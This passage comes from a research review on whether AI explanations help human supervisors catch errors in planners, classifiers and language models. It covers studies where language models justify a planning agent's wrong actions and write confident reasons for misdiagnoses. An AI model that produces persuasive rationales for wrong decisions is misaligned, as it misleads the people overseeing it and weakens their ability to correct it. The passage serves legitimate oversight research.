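*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) came closer to testing hidden detours. Participants ran a simulated restaurant kitchen and had to deliver three meals, each by its own deadline, while a planner suggested the next action. For three of the groups, the researchers deliberately made about 15% of the suggestions poor by replacing the best action with one that a later meal would need. Chopping a tomato for a later meal is a sensible thing to do in a kitchen, but doing it now makes another meal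 late.

Each of these groups had 15 people and saw a different kind of advice:

- The action alone might be "Chop the tomato."
- A causal explanation listed everything the action made possible, so the tomato was for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger.
- A subgoal explanation named the one meal the planner was working on, such as the salad.

All three groups followed good suggestions about equally often. People with subgoal explanations avoided more of the poor ones, and in one of the two games their difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant. The explanations seem to have helped people tell good suggestions from poor ones rather than made them more suspicious of all suggestions. But the groups were small, so a modest increase in how often people rejected good suggestions may not have been detected.

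The three versions of the tomato advice suggest why subgoals helped. The causal explanation is true whether the timing is good or bad. The subgoal explanation states which meal the planner is working toward, so a person who can see that the pasta is due first can object to that choice. Like the distance labels, this extra information makes a poor choice easier to recognize.

But every poor suggestion in this study was an action for a later meal, done too early. If the chef had taken a long way round the kitchen for the right meal, the subgoal would have looked correct. The hospital robot's detour is an error of this kind, because the robot takes corridor A to deliver the right medicine to the right ward. A subgoal would reveal the problem only if the robot were going that way to do something else first, such as collect the laundry. Das and colleagues also counted a poor suggestion as avoided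 if the person did anything else, even though that action might have been no better.

Participants then played a final game without advice. Those who had seen subgoal explanations delivered their meals with less delay than those who had received suggestions of mixed quality without explanations. They seem to have learned something about the task, which may be how they caught the poor suggestions earlier, because people need some idea of a better way before they can object to a detour.

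The maze and kitchen experiments did not vary how bad the bad advice was, but *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2023) did. Participants judged software that plans electricians' rounds of visits. Problems like this have so many valid solutions that a person has little chance of recognising the best one. One version returned nearly optimal plans, and another returned plans that were 30% worse. For comparison, the hospital robot's detour is 40% longer than the shortest route.

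In the first experiment, some participants watched the software improve its plan step by step, with a chart of the falling cost. This significantly raised trust in the poor version of the software but not in the good one, probably because almost any search looks like progress. The cost falls and then levels off, whether it ends near the best possible value or 30% above it. Displays of a planner's search like the ones Zou and Borst tested may therefore also raise trust in poor planners.

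The second experiment added a version of the software whose plans were 15% worse, and let some participants change the plans, either entirely by hand or by making one change and having the software work out the rest. Their trust then matched the software's quality significantly better. Liu and colleagues point out that people can easily tell which of two solutions is better even when they can't recognise the best one. Each change gives people a second solution to compare with the first, and if the new one is better, it shows that the original was a detour. However, the study measured trust in the software, not whether people accepted or rejected particular plans.

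If none of the changes people try improves a plan, the plan may be optimal or they may have missed a better one. Even a rough lower limit on the number of moves helps. Suppose the supervisor labels each square with its distance to the ward as if there were no walls. These labels never differ by more than 1 between neighbours, so they always pass the check. If the start is labelled 8, no route can take fewer than 8 moves. This proves that the 10-move route along B is at most 2 moves too long, though it may not be the shortest, while A could be as many as 6 too long. A hospital that can accept 2 extra moves could approve B without further search.

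### Detours that people wrongly reject

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a detour that the robot had good reason to take. In the city navigation experiment, when the goal lay just to the left but construction work blocked the way, some participants understood that the advice to go right was correct but turned left anyway, hoping that the direct way would work. The same hope led people to accept advice they had recognised as wrong if it pointed towards the goal. These were incidental observations, and the researchers don't report how often either happened.

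A supervisor who sends the robot down corridor B whenever it takes A for no reason they know of can waste more moves than they save. Suppose B is clear on 80 of 100 trips. The robot takes A on 19 of the 20 trips when B is blocked and, needlessly, on 8 of the 80 when it is clear, so it is right on 19 of the 27 trips when it takes A. Overruling it saves 4 moves if B is clear, but wastes 8 if B is blocked and the robot has to go four squares in and four back. Overruling it all 27 times would save 32 moves and waste 152.

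The supervisor should normally let the robot take A, even though B is usually clear, because the robot's choice of A is evidence that B is blocked. With these costs, overruling the robot is better only if B is clear on more than two thirds of the trips when it takes A. That would require the robot to take A needlessly on nearly half of the days when B is clear. The calculation changes if the supervisor can see that B is clear, or learns that the robot's policy turns left by default.

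An explanation can help by giving the hidden reason for a detour. For road navigation, Alsheeb and Brandão let the driver draw a preferred route and ask why the system didn't choose it. Their program looks for the smallest set of changes to the road network that would make the driver's route the fastest, and reports the facts behind those changes. In one example from central London, a driver wonders why the recommended route is so much longer than an almost straight one, and the explanation is that one street on the straight route is closed and another is one-way.

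A driver can also ask why the route doesn't pass through a particular place. This is harder to answer, because many routes pass through that place and some need much longer explanations than others. In one case, starting from the shortest such route gave an explanation with 11 changes. After trying other routes for 20 seconds, the program found one with only 4. One of the four reasons was that a main road was open, because closing it would push traffic onto the driver's route. This was correct, but not what the driver wanted to know.

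*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gupta and Sinop, 2025) addresses a common version of the problem, in which traffic makes a navigation app suggest an unusual route. Many roads may be congested at once, but only a few affect any one trip. The paper's algorithm finds a small set of congested roads that accounts for the change in route.

Some evidence suggests that people find such reasons useful. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, generated explanations in a similar way for the kind of maps that computer games and robots use. In their user study, these explanations improved people's understanding more than cost-based ones did, and people found them more satisfactory. This makes sense, since people can't learn from a cost total which fact about the map they are missing.

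As with model reconciliation, however, this kind of explanation repeats any error in the map, such as a closure that has already ended. Alsheeb and Brandão did not test their explanations on people. A useful test would include both current and expired closures, and let participants look at the street before they decide.

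## Experiments on explanations of deep-learning models

Explanations of neural networks seldom state a fact that people can check, such as a closed street that explains a driving route. Most mark part of an image or show similar cases, and people have to judge for themselves whether that supports the answer. But researchers have tested these explanations on far more people than they have tested explanations of planners, usually with enough wrong answers to show whether people notice the errors.

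### Matching parts of a picture

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked laypeople whether a classifier had correctly identified the species of a bird in a photograph. Half of its answers were wrong. Everyone saw the answer, the classifier's confidence and six reference pictures of the named species. One group of 60 saw nothing else. A second group also saw up to five pictures of that species that the classifier had found most similar to the photograph. Two more groups saw similar pictures with five pairs of matching patches marked, so they could compare, for example, the bird's beak with the beak in each picture. The matches were found by a different method for each of these two groups.

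The classifiers that came with examples or patches chose their answers by making such comparisons, so those explanations were reasonably faithful. The table adds sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the group averages.

| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 41% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Similar pictures | 33% | 4% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
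| Matched patches, first method | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Matched patches, second method | 53% | 14% | 1.17 | 0.50 |

Matched patches raised the catch rate by 9 to 12 points. But false alarms also rose and d′ hardly changed, so most of the gain seems to come from people being more willing to object. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted the classifier because some of the marked patches fell on uninformative background. Similar pictures, by contrast, made people object less often, whether the answer was right or wrong.

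Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar pictures tend to fool people, which is fair if the aim is to catch errors. But the group shown similar pictures had the highest d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. This comparison is rough, because a false-alarm rate as low as 4% makes d′ very sensitive to a few answers, and each group judged a different classifier on different photographs. It still matters because half the answers in the test were wrong, which favors people who distrust the classifier, whereas the classifiers were actually right on about 85% of bird photographs. If people had behaved the same way at that error rate, the group shown similar pictures would have made about 87% of its judgments correctly, compared with 83% for the group shown only the classifier's answers and 81% for the better of the two patch groups.

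The markings had some effect of their own. When the researchers kept the second matching method and its example pictures but hid the patches, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%.

On photographs of everyday objects, people did best with no explanation. They judged 81.6% of the answers correctly from the label and confidence alone, compared with 75.8% with similar pictures and 77 to 79% with matched patches. The groups again saw answers from different classifiers, but the result is plausible because most people can tell whether a picture shows a toaster, so an explanation adds little and may distract them.

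### Skin images

Expertise might change how people respond. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested laypeople and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right on 10 photographs and wrong on 2.

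The AI's answer came in one of four forms. Some people saw only the answer and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that can process images. The table shows how much each form changed people's accuracy compared with when they couldn't see the AI's answer.

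| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. The last column therefore shows how much the advice reduced people's ability to catch the AI's errors. The forms of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made people agree with it more. When the AI was wrong, written reasons did more harm than the answer alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The heat map had almost the same effect as giving no explanation.

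Written reasons still produced the largest gain in total accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare answer, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, written reasons would lead to higher total accuracy than the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people didn't adjust to its accuracy. A clinic that looked only at total accuracy would therefore choose written reasons, even though they left people worst at catching the AI's mistakes.

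The language model generated reasons to support the classifier's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In one case the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, a recognised warning sign of melanoma. A layperson has no easy way to know that some harmless moles share this feature. Xu and colleagues found few invented symptoms in the text, which more often presented ambiguous features as clear ones. They acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

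In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors chose among many possible skin diseases to diagnose each photograph. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist the AI's mistakes.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Doctors who are right about one time in nine can't become much less accurate, and a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI without becoming less accurate. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. But less skilled people would meet that definition more often even if they ignored the AI. A better measure would be how often doctors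 and students switched to a wrong diagnosis after the AI proposed it.

Written reasons raised doctors' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the AI's answer alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. But they made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI. Other forms of text may suit doctors better, since Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasons improved physicians' diagnoses by about 7% over an answer alone.

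### When the explanation itself is wrong

The statements in an AI's explanation can be true or false whether or not its answer is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the correctness of the explanation from that of the answer in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students, who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays on which an AI had suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

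Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. They compared the explanations with the X-rays, not with the network's computation, so their ratings did not measure faithfulness.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, though, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The most dangerous combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively accurate text, which made people about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. A text can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

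Poor explanations could also be useful, because a heat map that marked something irrelevant gave clinicians a reason to doubt the AI's suggestion. That doubt helped when the suggestion was wrong, but it also led them to reject correct suggestions. So explanations helped when their quality matched that of the answer, and did harm when it didn't. In the matching cases, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, perhaps because people could compare the place the text described with the place the heat map marked.

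A clinician can't tell in advance which kind of case they are looking at, so the effect of explanations in practice depends heavily on how often wrong suggestions come with good explanations. Wrong suggestions usually had worse explanations in this study, but the researchers deliberately selected X-rays to cover the full range of explanation quality, so this could be different in a hospital.

Clinicians' preferences would have been a bad way to choose a format. About 78% ranked text first or second of the four conditions, and heat maps ranked last on average, just behind no explanation. People also thought the AI with heat maps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

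### Learned policies

A supervisor can read a planner's goal, but a learned policy's goal may not be obvious from any one action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well explanations help people identify that goal in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four policies to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the policy's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the policy had.

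| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the policy at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The two forward-looking explanations did better than the two that covered only the next action, but only the video beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast's result came mostly from the policy that tried to lose a life, which people could recognise from the minus sign because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the reward forecast, people were right about 30% of the time on the other three goals.

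For every goal, the answer people chose most often after seeing the heat map was wrong. Towers and colleagues think people assumed that the network attended to the same things a human player with that goal would. If so, heat maps may be especially risky for explaining learned policies, because people will infer a strategy from the highlighted objects even though the map shows only what affected the next move.

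People's ratings ranked the explanations in a different order than their scores did. They rated the next action in words almost as highly as the video, although they did barely better than guessing with it, and they rated the reward forecast lowest. Confidence was also a poor guide, since people given the next action in words were very confident in 48 of their answers and got 21% of those right. Several participants said that the explanations or the task confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised all the scores.

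Knowing the goal doesn't tell a supervisor why a policy failed to reach it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, developed a way to explain such failures. Some policies come with a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after each action. The researchers trained a second network that works backwards from the action the user wanted and its result, and draws the scene that should have come before. For the hospital robot, it might draw corridor B without a bed, to show that the robot would have gone that way if the bed hadn't been there.

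Seventy people watched a simulated agent try to make coffee in a computer game. The recipes were odd (one ingredient was lava), so common sense was little help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agent fail or waste time. Participants had to choose the object and what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right by guessing. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot also came with a picture of the scene that would have led the agent to act correctly.

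People who saw these pictures found the cause in 64.9% of cases, against 26.5% for the others, and took no longer. They did better in every scenario. In the hardest one, where the recipe didn't need the missing object, 27% found the cause with the pictures and 3% without.

This is a large effect, and it helps people see which fact about the surroundings a choice depended on, which is normally hard to see in a neural network. The pictures work much like the map corrections in model reconciliation, since they give the person a specific thing to look for. But the test was favourable because the researchers deliberately trained the agents in a single unchanging room, so the generated scene was close to a picture of that room before anyone tampered with it. An ordinary photograph of the original room might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include one. For a policy that has learned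 to cope with many rooms, it may be less clear which scene the network should draw.

Participants also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, so they had to diagnose a failure, which is easier than noticing one. Those who saw the pictures reported more trust in the system, even though it failed in every scenario they watched.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Developers often choose between explanation methods by comparing faithfulness scores, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand a network better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using explanations whose accuracy they could set exactly.

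Researchers showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. That stretch covered 30 of the curve's 200 points, and similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere by chance, so people needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to know where to look. For some people the highlight covered the whole stretch, and for others the researchers shifted it to the side so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

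| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the highlight covered 70% of the points that mattered, or about 21 of 30, people did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Reducing the coverage to 55% made no meaningful difference. The results were too variable to show whether people did worse at 85% than at 100%. If real explanation methods behave like this, a developer could raise a method's score considerably without helping anyone, as long as the score stays below the level at which people start to learn the pattern. That level is unknown for the scores developers use, because most of those come from deletion tests.

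Even with a perfect highlight, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the rest stayed near chance. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule, while the other 11 gave a wrong description or said they had found no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the highlight without understanding the AI, or the rule may just be hard to put into words.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the poor highlights were useless or drew people away from the right place. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so any highlight that faithfully showed what the AI used marked the right part of the curve too. When a network relies on the wrong thing, such as the printed annotations on the chest X-rays, a faithful highlight marks the wrong part of the image. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the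 explanation separately, which would show whether people object when a faithful explanation reveals a bad reason.

### Predicting the AI or judging its decisions

Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict an AI's answer, whereas the bird and medical experiments measured whether people could tell if the answer was right. A supervisor may be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a supervisor who has learned that the hospital robot turns left by default can predict that it will take corridor A without knowing whether B is open. Another who is standing in an empty corridor B knows that A is a detour, but may not know why the robot chose it.

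Researchers disagree about how closely the ability to predict an AI's decisions is related to the ability to judge whether they are correct. Baer and colleagues think an explanation is unlikely to improve real decisions if it can't help people predict the AI in a simple, controlled task. This seems too strong. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could see that a highlighted path crossed a wall without knowing how the AI had found the path or what it would do in the next maze. Kayser and colleagues accept prediction as the closest measure of whether a model is fully transparent, but consider it of limited use in radiology because the AI's outputs are so nuanced.

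Direct evidence also favours separating how well people predict an AI's decisions from how well they make decisions with its help. In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues tested both, and the results for prediction did not carry over to decision-making. People's ratings of trust and preference didn't show how well they decided either.

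Prediction is still useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether a policy will go wrong next week, when corridor B is clear. For that, knowing the policy's habits matters more than having judged one trip correctly. The *Ms. Pac-Man* results are therefore some evidence about auditing a policy, but little evidence about whether people would catch a bad move.

Satisfaction is a less reliable measure of how well an explanation works. In the curve experiment, about 40% of people in the two groups with the worst highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, while predicting its answers at close to chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlight was fully correct, and then weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). Satisfaction and accuracy rose together in the coffee experiment, so ratings aren't always misleading. But they seem to be informative mainly when the explanation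 is already good, and a developer who relies on ratings doesn't know whether it is.

### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how accurately people chose between two options. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the AI's output. Each effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

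People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of this gain came from the answer. Adding an explanation to the answer improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the bird experiment, an effect of 0.09 would have been less than one percentage point of accuracy. The better patch method's advantage there was about 0.5 standard deviations, well above the average for explanations.

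Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the fact. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero.

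The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations that show which inputs mattered, including heat maps, had an average effect of 0.11, and examples had an average effect of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different answer, averaged −0.02. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so either could modestly help or harm. These counterfactuals don't compare two options as a planner's cost table does, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the contrastive explanations that planners can give.

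Haag argues that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task. The data are consistent with this, but the claim is hard to test with them because too few studies reported details such as the AI's accuracy or the quality of the explanations. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues also found a small additional effect of explanations, but it was not statistically significant.

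More seriously for oversight, the analysis pools total accuracy, which can rise while the catch rate falls. By that measure, written reasons in the skin experiment would count as a success, although laypeople's catch rate fell 6.5 points more with them than with the AI's answer alone.

The explanations rank differently by catch rate. Compared with an answer alone, only the matched patches clearly raised the catch rate, but they also caused more false alarms. Similar pictures lowered the catch rate by 8 points for birds and about 2 for skin, and also raised agreement with right answers. Heat maps changed the catch rate by less than a point for skin. Written reasons increased agreement the most, at least among laypeople, although adding a heat map to the text seems to have reduced the harm for clinicians. The pictures of expected scenes may be more useful than any of these, but participants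 in that experiment did not have to decide whether the agent had made a mistake.

Medical imaging studies have measured understanding and decision-making far more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 25 of the 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand the explanations found a benefit, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decision-making. Six studies measured safety; two found a benefit and two found harm.

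## Experiments on written explanations and reasoning traces

Text from a language model seldom looks plainly wrong, as a heat map can. Training makes the model good at producing plausible text, so when asked for reasons, it writes something that reads like reasons, whether or not it reflects what produced the answer. If the hospital supervisor asks a language model why the robot took corridor A, the model might answer that A avoids the crowd by the lifts. If the robot had taken B, the model could just as easily have written that B is more direct.

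### Reasons for wrong actions

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether language models would defend a planning agent's bad choices. The agent raises or lowers electricity generation to follow demand in Germany. Its reasoning can be read much like a planner's, since it keeps an explicit estimate of demand, scores its possible actions with a formula and looks four steps ahead. At each hourly step, a program gave a language model the agent's estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action (increase, decrease or hold), and the model had to explain the action in one sentence.

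The researchers gave each of three language models 20 steps on which the agent had acted wrongly. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the agent's own scores favoured an action in the opposite direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The numbers in the explanations were correct, but the models presented the wrong actions as cautious about costs, as smoothing out demand or as following the forecast.

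Raval and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce this rate, but tested none of them. The first is to ask the model whether the action was justified rather than why the agent chose it. The second is to have the model compare the action with the agent's next-best option. The third is to have two different models each write an explanation and to treat any disagreement as a warning. The comparison with the next-best option looks the most promising because it is a contrastive explanation. But the agent already has a score for each option, so a simple program could display the two scores without a language model.

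The prompt probably accounts for some of the result. It presented the action as the agent's deliberate choice, asked for the reason, and told the model to focus on practical implications and "not the math", so a model that supplied a reason was following instructions. Raval and colleagues defend the prompt as realistic but treat their rates as upper limits. They also settled the exact definition of a wrong action after running the experiment. The definition is odd, because an agent that picks its best-scoring action shouldn't have a better-scoring one available.

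Even so, a rate like this would make justifications very weak evidence that a decision was correct. Suppose a language model comments on 100 of the hospital robot's decisions, 10 of which are wrong. It justifies all 90 correct decisions and 85% of the wrong ones, the three models' combined rate. On average, it would justify 98.5 decisions, of which 8.5 are wrong. Reading a justification should therefore lower the supervisor's estimate of the chance of an error only from 10% to 8.6%. A comment that questioned the action would be a strong warning, but the supervisor would see an average of only three in 200 decisions.

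Nobody in this experiment read the sentences and acted on them, so it can't show whether operators would have believed them.

### Agreement without better decisions

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real applications for funding from a global health competition, deciding whether each was good enough for the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the application, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

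Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on a factual criterion. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a criterion that required judgement, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. This held equally for the 72 screeners with ties to MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and the other 156.

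The difference is probably partly because screeners can check a disputed fact in the application, with or without a rationale. They can't look up the answer to a question of judgement, so a confident paragraph influences them more. The researchers also tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections overruled them more often, particularly when they had a rationale to read. These screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the objections, so the finding doesn't show that reading closely led them to overrule GPT-4.

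The versions of the study differ on whether the AI improved decisions, measured against an expert panel's verdicts. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version covering 3,002 decisions, screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version as finding that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In both versions, screeners complied more when the AI gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

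According to Wright, the rationales also led screeners to reject more entries that the panel would have passed. A hospital supervisor who reads a persuasive case for overruling the robot could make the same kind of mistake. But the panel's verdict is a less objective standard than the position of a wall in a maze, because it is an opinion. A screener who disagreed with the panel on a matter of judgement was not necessarily wrong.

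*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving their accuracy. People who saw only the predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or none.

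### Explanations against probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students were given visual puzzles in which they chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heat map.

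| | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though no more confident. Reading the explanation increased their confidence without improving their accuracy. Explanations also did not help in the cases that matter most for oversight, where the AI was wrong and the person had first disagreed with it. In those cases, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

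A second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. Students working alone solved 24.6% of them. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, and they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who also read a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but solved only 16.2% of the puzzles it got wrong. Students who saw the AI's probabilities followed 75.8% of its right answers and solved 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong.

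To recover, participants had to reject the AI's answer and choose the correct one. Someone who saw that the AI was wrong but picked another wrong panel got no credit, so participants caught the AI's errors at least as often as these figures show, and probably more often. The differences in recovery across the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The comparison also involved two different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The two groups therefore saw different mistakes, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities were also more informative than a single confidence score, because every panel had one. If the AI gives 35% to one panel and 30% to another, a person knows which alternative to examine. The display is a little like a planner's cost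 table, but without the reasons for each figure.

Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious about the result. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of their paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract stated that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In a revision posted on 18 August 2026, they dropped that title and concluded that no single kind of support works best on every task. The new conclusion fits the evidence better, because a p-value of 0.055 from groups of 20 is too weak to support a general warning about fluent text, although it doesn't show that explanations and probabilities are equally good.

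If the percentages are roughly right, the better format would depend on how reliable the AI is. If a share p of its answers are right, people would be correct on 0.842p + 0.162(1 − p) of the puzzles with explanations and 0.758p + 0.375(1 − p) with probabilities. Explanations are better when p is above about 72%, assuming people behave the same way at every level of reliability. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 77% of the puzzles right with explanations and 72% with probabilities, but they would correct fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes with explanations as with probabilities. Written reasons involved the same trade-off in the skin-image experiment.

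### Finding the false step

A reasoning trace gives people more to check than a paragraph defending the answer, because they can look for a step that fails. The layout of the steps may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared traces that GPT-5 wrote in six formats for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

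Fifty people took part. Each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, and had to pick the faulty step or say there was none.

| Format | False alarms | Planted errors located | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, with the share that agreed | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
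| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

People who read plain steps found the most planted errors and reported the fewest errors that weren't there. This suggests that plain steps helped them tell good traces from bad ones, rather than just changing how willing they were to object.

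The false-alarm rates come from very few answers, though. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 correct traces for plain steps and 5 in 26 for the plan format. A difference of three answers could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much larger and harder to dismiss as chance.

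The mismatch with people's preferences is also small, since 13 people liked the plan format best and 11 liked plain steps best. People also rated plain steps the easiest to understand and the most suitable to rely on. Their impressions of the series of smaller problems were more misleading. More people chose it than any other format as the best for critical evaluation and for locating errors, but it had the highest false-alarm rate.

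It isn't clear why a plan might hinder readers. They may approve of the plan and then skim the steps that carry it out, where a wrong calculation would be. Different prompts produced the six formats, so the traces also differed in length and wording, and either could be the cause.

The test was fairly easy in some respects. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and people saw the same problem in six formats, so they could notice a false step by comparing it with the correct version in another trace. The planted errors were also obvious. None of the traces took a needlessly long route to a right answer, so the results don't show whether any format helps people notice unnecessary steps.

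### Traces of longer tasks

An AI agent working on the web can produce far more text than a person wants to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each of three studies.

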